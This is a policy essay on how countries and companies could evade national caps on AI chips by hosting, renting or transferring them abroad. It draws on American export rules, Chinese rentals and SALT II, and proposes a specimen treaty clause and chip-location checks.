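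An approved company could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the trusted group, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. An approved American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. With a million identical chips, it could have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the trusted group and up to 70,000 in any one country outside it, such as Malaysia.

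The United States had different reasons for this limit than Soviet negotiators had in the 1970s. The Soviets feared that American weapons in allied hands would add to American strength. BIS worried that chips abroad were easier to steal or divert, and it wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI.

The percentages applied to the computing power that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, not to chips that it rented. Suppose an approved American company owned 100,000 chips, half of them abroad, and wanted to use 20,000 more in Japan. Buying them would have raised its foreign share to 58 per cent (70,000 / 120,000), above the limit. If a Japanese firm had bought the chips and rented their computing power to the American company, that company's foreign share would have stayed at 50 per cent. The Japanese firm's promise not to rent to companies from outside the trusted group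 would not have prevented this, because an American customer is inside the group.

BIS used two other ways of counting for countries in the middle tier, which were neither trusted allies nor under an American arms embargo. One was a quota for each country, measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of the numbers it handles. Each country could receive 790 million units from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS could double the quota if the country's government gave security assurances.

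The other was an allowance for individual companies that had passed a security review. Each could install up to 633 million units (about 40,000 high-end chips at the same rate) in a given country in early 2025, and up to 5,064 million (about 320,000 chips) in 2027. BIS aimed to keep these companies about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

A chip in Malaysia could therefore have counted against Malaysia's quota, the allowance of the company that bought it, or an American owner's worldwide percentages, depending on who owned it and what approval that owner had. Chips that an owner moved elsewhere or resold stopped counting against the quotas and allowances, though moving them to another country still required authorisation.

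None of these limits took effect in practice. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) came out on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying. The Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule but did not formally remove it from the regulations until November 2026.

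### Chinese laboratories and rented chips

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the company itself was in another country. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its own worldwide licensing system. When BIS decided not to enforce the rule, some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

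BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy high-end chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, without the required licences. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

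For Chinese companies, renting computing power was simpler than buying chips through a subsidiary. The licence requirement covered supplying chips to a Chinese-owned company, so a Malaysian or Indonesian operator could buy them for its own data centre and rent computing power to a Chinese customer. The chips never entered China or belonged to the customer. BIS warned in May 2025 of possible consequences for letting Chinese companies use American chips to train or run AI models, but the practice continued.

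American officials began to look closely at Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips after Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, released its Kimi K3 model. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Moonshot had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. It also looked for capacity in European data centres, mainly to run models but with some questions about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. These reports show that at least one leading laboratory wanted such access enough to commit large sums, but they don't show how much of its training took place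 abroad.

Nvidia had also begun to restrict the trade. In early November, Downing reported that the company's partners abroad had to do 51 per cent of their rental business with non-Chinese customers, which would still have left up to 49 per cent for Chinese ones.

Chinese companies got around an American export control by renting chips abroad. China had not agreed to that control, and neither China nor the United States is subject to a national cap, so the companies did not evade one. The rentals are still evidence of how a cap might fail, because they show that a company can use large numbers of chips that its own country neither owns nor hosts.

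### The American rule of November 2026

The US government responded with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) used the vocabulary of the SALT talks, saying it wanted to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews each application individually. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media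 companies use to recommend products or posts.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 high-end chips at Perkins Coie's conversion rate, or 2 per cent of what a single approved company could have installed in a middle-tier country in early 2025. Operators must add up the performance of data centres they have linked to work as one. A laboratory that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators might stay below the threshold, though it would find it very hard to train one large model across them.

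The rule also applies to data centres that change customers after receiving their chips. An operator in Thailand that buys chips for local users needs a licence if it later rents many of them to a Chinese laboratory. Operators that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. BIS treats some past rentals as legally doubtful, but Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about them are contestable.

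BIS added a general licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers meet reporting requirements. An American company can therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one for the same chips.

The United States cannot legally bind these countries as a treaty binds its parties, but it can threaten to restrict their supply of chips. BIS said it would watch for governments that tolerated evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or lower standing in the export control system. The threat is credible because these countries depend on American-designed chips.

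### What losing access may cost

The rule led Moonshot to scrap its Indonesian deal in the week of the announcement. The longer-term effect is less certain. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), the tighter American restrictions threaten to slow the training of Chinese models and widen the performance gap with American rivals.

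The News International also reported delays to flagship models from Z.AI, including GLM-5.5, and from DeepSeek. It attributed the delays both to US restrictions on Chinese access to overseas data centres and to steps by OpenAI and Anthropic that made it harder for rivals to train on their models' outputs, a technique called distillation. The delays therefore cannot show how much of the slowdown came from losing access to chips.

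Chinese laboratories also have legal alternatives. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still lets them buy some American chips under licence, but it limits shipments to China to half of American sales and requires screening of remote users. They can also use Chinese chips, although their willingness to pay for Nvidia hardware abroad suggests that they do not consider these an adequate replacement.

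### China's draft controls on its own exports

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to the country's export controls. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The additions cover foundation models, AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

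The draft concerns technology, meaning designs, methods and models, and would not limit how many chips Chinese companies could own or rent abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them through a programming interface. A Chinese company could thus use a restricted model running in China to answer requests from customers in Indonesia, but would need permission to install the model on servers in Indonesia. The list is not yet final, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

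The American rule and the Chinese draft could both apply to the same rented data centre. If a Chinese laboratory wanted to run a restricted model on 1,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the data centre's operator would need an American licence to provide the computing power, and the laboratory would probably need Chinese permission to send the model there.

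## When moving chips abroad evades a national cap

A national cap could count the chips located in a country, the chips its companies own, or the chips they use. Moving chips abroad can change one of these totals without changing the others. The example below is invented.

Country A has accepted a cap of 10 million standard chips and already holds 10 million, all on its own soil and owned and used by its own companies. Another 3 million chips then go to country H, a friendly state that has not signed the treaty and has no AI chips yet. A standard chip here is one H100-equivalent, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines as a total processing performance of 15,824 units. The same draft puts the price of 16 such chips at around $500,000 in 2025, so 3 million would cost roughly $94 billion, excluding buildings and power. A rival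 would probably notice a move of that size, but it might not know who was using the chips.

### The six cases

The table gives A's total under each way of counting, in millions of chips, then the computing power A can really use. The last column adds A's and H's chips together, as a rival might count them.

| Case | By host | By owner | By user | Power A can use | A and H together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
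| 1. A's company owns and uses the chips in H | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2. H's company owns them and rents 80% back to A | 10 | 10 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 13 |
| 3. H owns and uses them alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 4. H trains a model on them and gives A the model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10, plus the model | 13 |
| 5. A held 12 million at signature and gives H the surplus 2 million | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
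| 6. A factory in a third state ships them straight to H, which owns and uses them | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 |

If A's company runs its own data centre in H, A can use 13 million chips, 30 per cent more than the cap allows. A count by host gives A only 10 million because it leaves out the 3 million chips in H, which a count by owner would include. Counting by host has a practical advantage, since inspectors can visit a building and count the chips inside, and it works as long as every chip stays at home.

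If a cap counts chips by owner, A can evade it by selling the chips and renting them back. If H's company buys all 3 million and rents 80 per cent of them to A, A can use 12.4 million (10 + 0.8 × 3), although it hosts and owns only 10 million. The 80 per cent also needs a definition, because it could mean 2.4 million chips all year or all 3 million on four days out of five. The average is the same, but renting all 3 million at once gives A a larger cluster for a single training run.

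A might not have planned this. H's company may have bought the chips for local customers and then found that A's laboratories paid best. If the test is the effect on A's computing power, A has still evaded the cap. But under a clause like Article XII of SALT II, A could reply that "circumvent" implies intent and that it rents chips as everyone else does.

Counting chips by who uses them also has a weakness. If A installs 3 million more chips at home and rents them to H's companies, A's total stays at 10 million, even though A has 13 million chips in its territory and could take back the extra ones by ending the contracts.

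When H's own companies, universities and government use all the chips, A gains no computing power, and all three methods correctly give 10 million. Like the Trident sale, this sale strengthens an ally without changing the seller's total. But H's company could sign a rental contract with A a month later, which would turn the sale into a lease-back without moving any chips.

A finished model is harder to classify because A receives no computing power. Suppose H uses its 3 million chips for 100 days to train a model and then sends A a copy. That work takes 300 million chip-days, or 30 days on A's 10 million chips. A's chips stay free for other work, so for those 100 days A is about as well off as if it had 13 million. None of the three methods shows this, because H hosts, owns and uses the chips. H could also keep the model and let A query it over the internet, which would give A much of the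 benefit of H's chips without a rental contract.

Whether this is evasion depends mostly on who commissioned the model. If A supplied the code, data and researchers, H was working as A's contractor, and A in effect used H's chips. If H trained the model for its own purposes and published it for anyone to download, A's rival got it too, and it would be strange to count the gain against A alone. A model that H developed itself but shares only with its allies falls in between.

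A different problem arises if A has more chips than the cap allows when it signs, because it has promised to get rid of the surplus. Suppose A has 12 million chips under a cap of 10 million and ships the extra 2 million to H instead of scrapping them. If H owns and uses them, A has only 10 million. But the rival accepted the cap expecting 2 million chips to disappear, and they are still running in a country friendly to A. The shipment evades the duty to reduce, even though A keeps no access to the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts surplus and even broken chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. If a cap borrowed that rule, A's total would stay at 12 million after the shipment.

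A country could be strongly tempted to ship its surplus abroad, since 2 million chips cost more than $60 billion new at 2025 prices. The real surplus might be much larger than in the example. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries were capped at China's present level, the United States would have to give up about eight-ninths of its chips. A higher cap would shrink the American surplus, and unequal caps might remove it, but China is unlikely to accept having less computing power permanently.

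Chips that go straight from a factory in a third state to H never enter A, even if a company from A designed them. This doesn't change A's total, which depends on who owns and uses the chips once they arrive. But under a ban on transfers, A can argue that it never held the chips and so transferred nothing. The factory's government, such as Taiwan's, may also be outside the treaty. The draft agreement suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party.

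### How recent proposals treat chips abroad

The proposals published in 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid addressing which country's total a chip abroad counts toward. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, one of them from 2024. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and six track chips as factories produce them, but only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry that records each chip's owner and location and is updated at every sale. Such a registry would reveal a data centre that A's company owned in H, but not a lease-back, because renting a chip changes neither its owner nor its location.

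*An International Agreement* would deny AI chips to countries like H. Parties must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval. The draft needs no national totals because it limits each training run to 10^24 operations. H's 3 million chips could perform that many in about six minutes at full speed, so even one large host outside the agreement would leave a very large gap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also relies on exclusion. Members of its proposed Secure Chips Agreement would promise not to use their most advanced chips for excessively risky training, and non-members would have restricted access to such chips.

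Plan A, the American-Chinese deal recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would instead begin with the two powers and, according to Rodriguez and Cox, eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyses the plan's verified pause, adds that each side would declare its computing power and inspectors would count chips. These two principles can conflict while H is still outside the deal. If a company from A rented chips in H, A's regulator would be responsible for the company, but inspectors would have no right to enter the building that houses the chips.

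*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes closest to counting chips by user. Each company would log all the computing power it uses, measured in hours of chip time, so a log kept by A's company ought to include the chips it rents in H. But the proposed cap applies to a share of that computing power, not to the total. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate the effect of a 15 per cent limit on the share spent making models more capable. That limit would allow 1.5 million chips for such research out of 10 million, and 1.86 million out of 12.4 million, so renting chips abroad would still raise the ceiling.

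None of this has taken effect. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. The US and Chinese governments did agree that month on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

### Where the comparison with missiles fails

When the United States sold Trident missiles to Britain, they left American command, and Washington cannot borrow Britain's 64 launch tubes. A company that sells a chip to H, however, can be using it again within seconds of logging in. Control over the British missiles was stable enough for a minister to describe it to Parliament in one sentence, whereas the two companies can change who controls a rented chip overnight by amending their contract, and no satellite photograph would show the change.

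Chips also differ from missiles because what they produce can be copied to another country. British missiles stay in Britain's force, but H can use its chips to produce a model and send A a copy of the file while keeping its own. A can then run the model on as many of its chips as it likes. The closest parallel in the SALT talks was the blueprint, which Soviet negotiators tried to cover in 1975. But an ally with a blueprint still had to build the missile, while A already has the chips to run the model.

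Other differences between missiles and chips favour the seller. Nobody buys Trident for civilian use, but H may want chips for hospitals, banks or translation, so a large chip purchase is weaker evidence of a plan to evade the cap. British missiles could also reach Soviet territory whoever commanded them, while chips in H affect A's rival only through what someone does with them. This is a reason to care more about who uses the chips than about which country hosts them.

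### What reduces the gain from chips abroad

Distance reduces A's gain somewhat. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 8,000 kilometres away takes at least 80 milliseconds. Chips that train one model together exchange results constantly, so A would find it hard to train a single model on H's 3 million chips and its own 10 million. But it could have H's chips train a separate model.

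Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that training depends much less on location than inference (the computing that answers users' requests), which works better near users. A would therefore probably send training to H and serve its own population from home. Distance would affect the kind of work A moved abroad more than the amount.

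H's government also has power over chips on its territory. Brookings notes that even close allies may have laws that compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations. A host also gains leverage if another country's AI industry comes to depend on sites that are costly to move. In the worst case, H could seize the chips, leaving A with 10 million of its 12.4 million. Chips in H are therefore worth less to A than chips at home. This should reassure the rival only a little, since A presumably chose H because it did not expect a quarrel.

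Chips abroad may also be easier to attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain for supporting American military and intelligence operations.

H's own needs are probably the firmest limit on A's access, because A cannot use a chip while H is using it. A gets 2.4 million of the 3 million chips if it rents 80 per cent, 1.5 million if it rents half, and 600,000 if it rents a fifth. According to Just Security, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are intent on using AI to transform their oil-dependent economies. Governments with such plans are unlikely to lease out most of their chips for long. But a small country with cheap power and few AI companies would have good reason to do so, and a rival could reasonably ask why it wanted 3 million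 chips.

Countries that send chips abroad do not always regard a host's chips as part of their own supply. CNAS (2025) advised the American government to keep building data centres with the two Gulf states, but with safeguards to prevent those states from overtaking the United States in computing power.

### Whether an ally's growth is evasion

Even if H uses every chip itself, the rival now faces 13 million chips in two friendly countries, up from 10 million when it accepted its own cap. Some Western writing supports its suspicion that the two form a single bloc. Carnegie Endowment (2026) urges democracies to form partnerships that would let them "collectively dominate the AI value chain". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask why a treaty should count these countries' chips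 separately when they are encouraged to compete together.

The opposing argument is that H never signed the treaty and may want AI for the same reasons as anyone else. Companies from A may also have ordinary reasons to build there. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes American and allied cloud operators as drawn to places with cheap power, few infrastructure hurdles and financial incentives.

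The amount of computing involved may also be small. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cites an estimate that the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" and France's larger projects would together make up perhaps 2 per cent of global computing supply once they opened in 2027. Added to the roughly 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance already in the United States, that would be an increase of less than 3 per cent (2 / 75), although the two figures measure slightly different things. Gulf projects could be much larger. Just Security quotes an unnamed American official suggesting that the most powerful AI training site in 2029 might be in the United Arab Emirates.

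Counting allies' chips together would also give H some control over how many chips A could keep. If H bought another million on its own initiative, A would have to scrap a million or break the treaty. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe could use group limits because every member of each group had signed it and accepted a ceiling of its own.

It is also unclear which countries belong to which group. Just Security reports that the Trump administration partly defended its Gulf deals by arguing that China would otherwise supply the chips. A country that bought from both sides could be counted in both totals or in neither. Checking rental contracts across every friendly country would also be expensive. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cooperation is sustainable when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains.

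Allies would resent such a count. Allies in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule were among the critics of its caps on imported computing power, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Washington set those caps alone, as a friendly government, and would find it harder to defend a limit it had negotiated with Beijing.

Given these objections, a treaty should not treat H's growth as evasion merely because H is A's ally. Leaving allies out of the cap still favours the side with richer allies, as it did in SALT II, and a rival may demand a higher cap in return. H's growth also looks less independent if it follows A's cap too closely. If H had bought no chips for years and then ordered 3 million just after A reached its ceiling, with loans from A's government, the rival would have good reason to ask for the contracts. Under a rule like Article XII, the rival would still have to prove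 that the chips were being used for A.

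## What a non-circumvention clause for AI chips would have to cover

A clause for chips could avoid much of the argument over proof that Article XII invites by specifying in advance which chips abroad count against A. Most of the arms treaties instead banned transfers, which works for weapons with no civilian buyers. A clause for chips can allow civilian sales to H if it counts the chips that A keeps using.

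### Non-members in the most detailed draft treaty

The most detailed treaty text on AI chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. By default, it would approve chip sales between parties and deny sales to countries like H. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between parties, would need the consent of an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. This rule is stricter because the drafters feared that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

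The drafters see the right to own chips as a reason for H to join. If the cap is meant only to balance two powers, though, excluding H goes further than necessary, because it would deny H all 3 million chips to stop A from renting some of them.

The draft is less strict about remote use and would still let outsiders rent chips inside party states, where inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. The commentary mentions, as possible further steps, banning these rentals or outsiders' access to AI models over the internet. A could also rent any number of chips in another party state, because the draft sets no national totals. A treaty with a national cap would need a rule for chips rented abroad.

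The draft's article on restricted research is a better model for such a rule. It bars parties from assisting prohibited research by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing chips. In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and each of the three states is responsible for its own part. A lease-back can also involve three countries.

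### Which chips count

A chip clause should count the chips themselves, including those in transit or in storage, whereas SALT II counted launchers but not the missiles inside them. It should also measure the chips by performance, because a company could otherwise keep the same number abroad while replacing each one with a much faster model. Finally, the clause should cover chips that a party's companies order from a foreign factory for delivery to H, since A could otherwise argue that it never held them.

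Chip-making machines and chip designs need separate treatment, because H could use them to make chips that nobody in A had shipped. The 1975 Soviet draft covered components and blueprints for a similar reason. A treaty cannot count a blueprint toward a chip total, so the clause would have to restrict this kind of help directly.

Counting chips only by host, only by owner or only by user leaves a gap. The simplest fix is for each party's total to include, once, every chip that the party or its companies host, own or use. Chips that A's company owned or rented in H would then count against A, and so would chips on A's soil that H's companies rented. But an American company's chips in China would count against both countries, and few companies would build in the other power's territory unless the two governments agreed to assign such chips to one of them.

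The clause also has to specify how much of a rental counts. Counting each rental at its highest level in the quarter would stop A from hiding a short, very large rental in a yearly average, but it would penalise companies that need extra chips for only a few days.

A clause this broad could obstruct ordinary trade. A bank in A that rents 50 chips in H poses no threat to the cap, and requiring a report of every such contract would give the inspectors more paperwork than they could handle. The American rule of November 2026 deals with this by setting a threshold of about 760 high-end chips. A treaty could ignore rentals below 1,000 chips for each group of related companies, but a thousand groups could then rent almost a million chips. It would therefore need a ceiling on all the small rentals together, perhaps 100,000 chips, or 1 per cent of A's cap.

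### Companies and retained access

Article XII mentions only other states, but companies own most AI chips. The clause should therefore name companies and copy the test in American export rules, which is based on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Joint ventures need a further rule, such as counting the larger of a company's share of the equity and its share of the computing power. Suppose A's company owns 40 per cent of a data centre in H with 1 million chips, but its contract reserves 70 per cent of the computing power. The rule would add 700,000 chips to A's total, and giving the partner more equity would not reduce that figure.

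The clause's central test would be whether the seller retains access to the chips, meaning that it can choose, now or later, what they compute. Article XII of SALT II had no such test, and one would have made the argument over Trident clearer. Providing software updates does not by itself give a seller retained access, just as servicing Britain's missiles did not let Washington launch them. A seller that can reserve the chips at a month's notice does retain access, even before it uses that option.

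Questions that A's citizens send to a model running in H are harder to classify, because they also use H's chips. A treaty could count only the capacity that a contract reserves for A's government or companies and ignore services that an operator offers to the public on equal terms, since it could not sensibly count every question.

### Models trained abroad and surplus chips

If A commissions a model that H trains and hands over, the clause could count H's chips against A while the training lasts. Evidence of a commission would include money, code, data or staff from A. The clause should also apply if H gives the model to A on privileged terms, because otherwise H and A could describe any commission as H's own idea. It should not cover models that anyone can download.

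This rule would cover some models that H developed for itself and then shared with its allies. H might reasonably complain that its own research had reduced the number of chips A could keep. A narrower rule would avoid that complaint, but it would require proof of a commission, which H and A would both have strong reasons to hide.

Surplus chips are easier to deal with, because a clause could copy the rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues that keeps them in the total until inspectors certify their destruction. The clause could also let A sell them lawfully. If H had joined the treaty and had room under its own cap, A could ship surplus chips there, and H's total would rise by the amount A's fell. A would have a strong financial reason to sell the chips rather than scrap them. NATO members passed on surplus tanks in much the same way.

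### Chips already abroad

Companies from both powers already run data centres abroad, and neither government would readily close them on the day a treaty took effect. START I handled a similar problem by exempting existing patterns of cooperation, but that exemption had no maximum quantity or end date.

An exemption for chips should list the sites and cap the computing power at each one. Suppose it covered 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7.9 billion units of total processing performance at 15,824 per H100. If the cap limited the number of chips rather than their performance, owners could replace them with chips four times as fast and add the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. An end date is easier to accept for chips than for missiles because chips last only a few years, so the exemption could expire about when their owners would replace them anyway.

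An equal allowance for each power would look fairer than START's one-sided exemption, but the power with more chips abroad when the treaty is signed would still benefit more. That is probably the United States, so China might demand a lower allowance or something else in exchange.

### The host country

A treaty between A and its rival cannot bind H, so inspectors could not enter H's data centres without its consent. The clause could close this gap by letting parties send chips only to countries that admit inspectors. H could admit them without joining the treaty, as Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

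Allies would probably resist, as NATO governments did in the 1970s. This clause would let H buy as many chips as it wanted for its own use, which would remove part of the objection. But H would still have to admit inspectors acting partly for A's rival, and H's companies might worry that inspections would expose their customers' secrets. The condition would work only if both powers enforced it, since H could otherwise buy from the one with looser requirements.

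H could also join and accept its own cap. That would limit the total across A and H, but A could still rent most of H's chips, so the clause would have to apply between parties too. The treaty could make such rentals legal by letting parties trade allowances, as members of each group could under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. H could then give up 2.4 million chips of its allowance for as long as A rented that many.

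Under a joint cap, A and H would share one total, so movements between them would not matter to anyone else, though the rival would still have to watch for chips leaving the group. H would have to sign and accept that A's purchases could use up H's room to grow. A country that wants chips for its own industry has little reason to agree to that unless A guarantees it a share of the cap.

### An agreed reading and a body for complaints

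A chip clause would need more precise terms than Article XII, which American negotiators preferred to leave ambiguous, because the definitions of terms such as "use" and "commission" determine whether a party is over its cap. The two sides could sign an annex of definitions and worked examples, modeled on SALT II's Agreed Statements. The six cases would make a reasonable first set of examples. However, precise terms are harder to agree on than the vague wording that Gromyko accepted in 1978.

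Complaints also need a body that can rule on them, which SALT II's Standing Consultative Commission could not do. *An International Agreement* improves on SALT II by setting deadlines. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the executive council can order more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

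A weakness of the draft treaty is that its council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, also require consensus, so either power could block an inspection of a friendly host country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. With only two powers on the council, a better rule might be to count disputed chips against the accused party until it showed that they should not count. A rival could abuse this rule by filing weak complaints, so the treaty would have to limit the number of complaints, much as the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory.

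### A specimen clause

The following text is the author's illustration. No government or research group has proposed it, and the numbers and the date are placeholders.

> 1. No Party shall circumvent the limits of this Treaty through another State, a company or any other person, whatever its intention.
> 2. Every chip that a Party or its companies host, own or use counts once against that Party. Rented chips count at the highest number rented in each quarter.
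> 3. Chips that train a model abroad count against a Party that commissions the model or receives it on privileged terms.
> 4. Surplus chips count until they are counted under another Party's cap or the Commission certifies their destruction.
> 5. Parties and their companies may supply chips, chip-making equipment or technical help only to States that admit the Commission's inspectors.
> 6. Chips at sites listed in Annex A are exempt from paragraph 2, up to 500,000 standard chips for each Party, until 31 December 2030.
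> 7. The Commission shall rule on complaints within 60 days, applying the examples in Annex B. If it cannot agree, disputed chips count until the accused Party shows that they should not.

Paragraph 1 is as broad as Article XII but avoids arguments about intent. Annex B would contain the definitions, including which joint ventures count as a party's "companies" and which small rentals are exempt.

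The table applies three texts to the six cases. The transfer ban is written in the style of New START's, but without New START's exemption. For Article XII and the transfer ban, the table assumes a cap that counts only chips on a party's own soil. For the specimen, it gives A's total under a cap of 10 million.

| Case | Article XII | Plain transfer ban | Specimen clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A's company owns and uses 3 million chips in H | Probably a breach, if the rival can prove the use | No breach, as A's company still owns them | 13 million, over the cap |
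| 2. H's company owns them and rents 80% back to A | Arguable; A can deny any intent to evade | Breach if A sold the chips to H | 12.4 million, over the cap |
| 3. H owns and uses them alone | Probably no breach | Breach if A sold them | 10 million, lawful if H admits inspectors |
| 4. H trains a model on them and gives it to A | Unclear | Covers a sale of the chips but not the model | 13 million during the training, if A commissioned the model or got privileged terms |
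| 5. A ships 2 million surplus chips to H | Arguably evades the duty to reduce | Breach | 12 million, over the cap |
| 6. A foreign factory supplies H directly | Probably no breach | Probably no breach, as A never held them | 10 million, lawful if H admits inspectors |

The transfer ban gives poor results in the most important cases. It allows A's own data centre in H, which adds 3 million chips to A's computing power, but forbids a sale to H's hospitals that adds nothing to it. Article XII would allow the hospital sale and probably forbid the data centre, but the rival would have to prove its case. The specimen gives more definite answers, though they depend on what inspectors could find out in H.

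### Registers of chips

To apply such a clause, the parties would have to know where each chip is, who owns it and who uses it, so they would first need a register. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires one within 120 days, updated at least every 90 days. It would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. It would not list owners or users, so a treaty that counted chips by owner or user would have to add them.

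*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. New chips suit this method because few factories make them. Chips that companies already have are harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia sells partly through server builders and a few large distributors, which pass chips on to many small resellers. They warn that sellers can forge documents and hide buyers behind shell companies.

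The draft's estimates suggest how much a party could leave off the register. According to its commentary, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find sites of 1,000 chips, and finding sites of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Hiding 3 million chips in sites of 1,000 would take 3,000 buildings, each with staff and power contracts, so a large evasion would be difficult to keep secret.

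### Location checks by signal delay

A register is only useful if the chips are where it places them. In the leading remote check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The chip's greatest possible distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of signals in optical fibre, so a reply after 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 kilometres of the landmark. Several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and an owner can easily fake them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

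The accuracy depends heavily on how many landmarks are near the chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured this on rented chips. In one test with 30 landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The test ruled out nine of 11 false locations but could not tell the true site, Sofia, from Reykjavik. With 169 landmarks around the world, one of which they discarded because its reading was physically impossible, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. They placed an older chip with fewer landmarks nearby within 270 kilometres.

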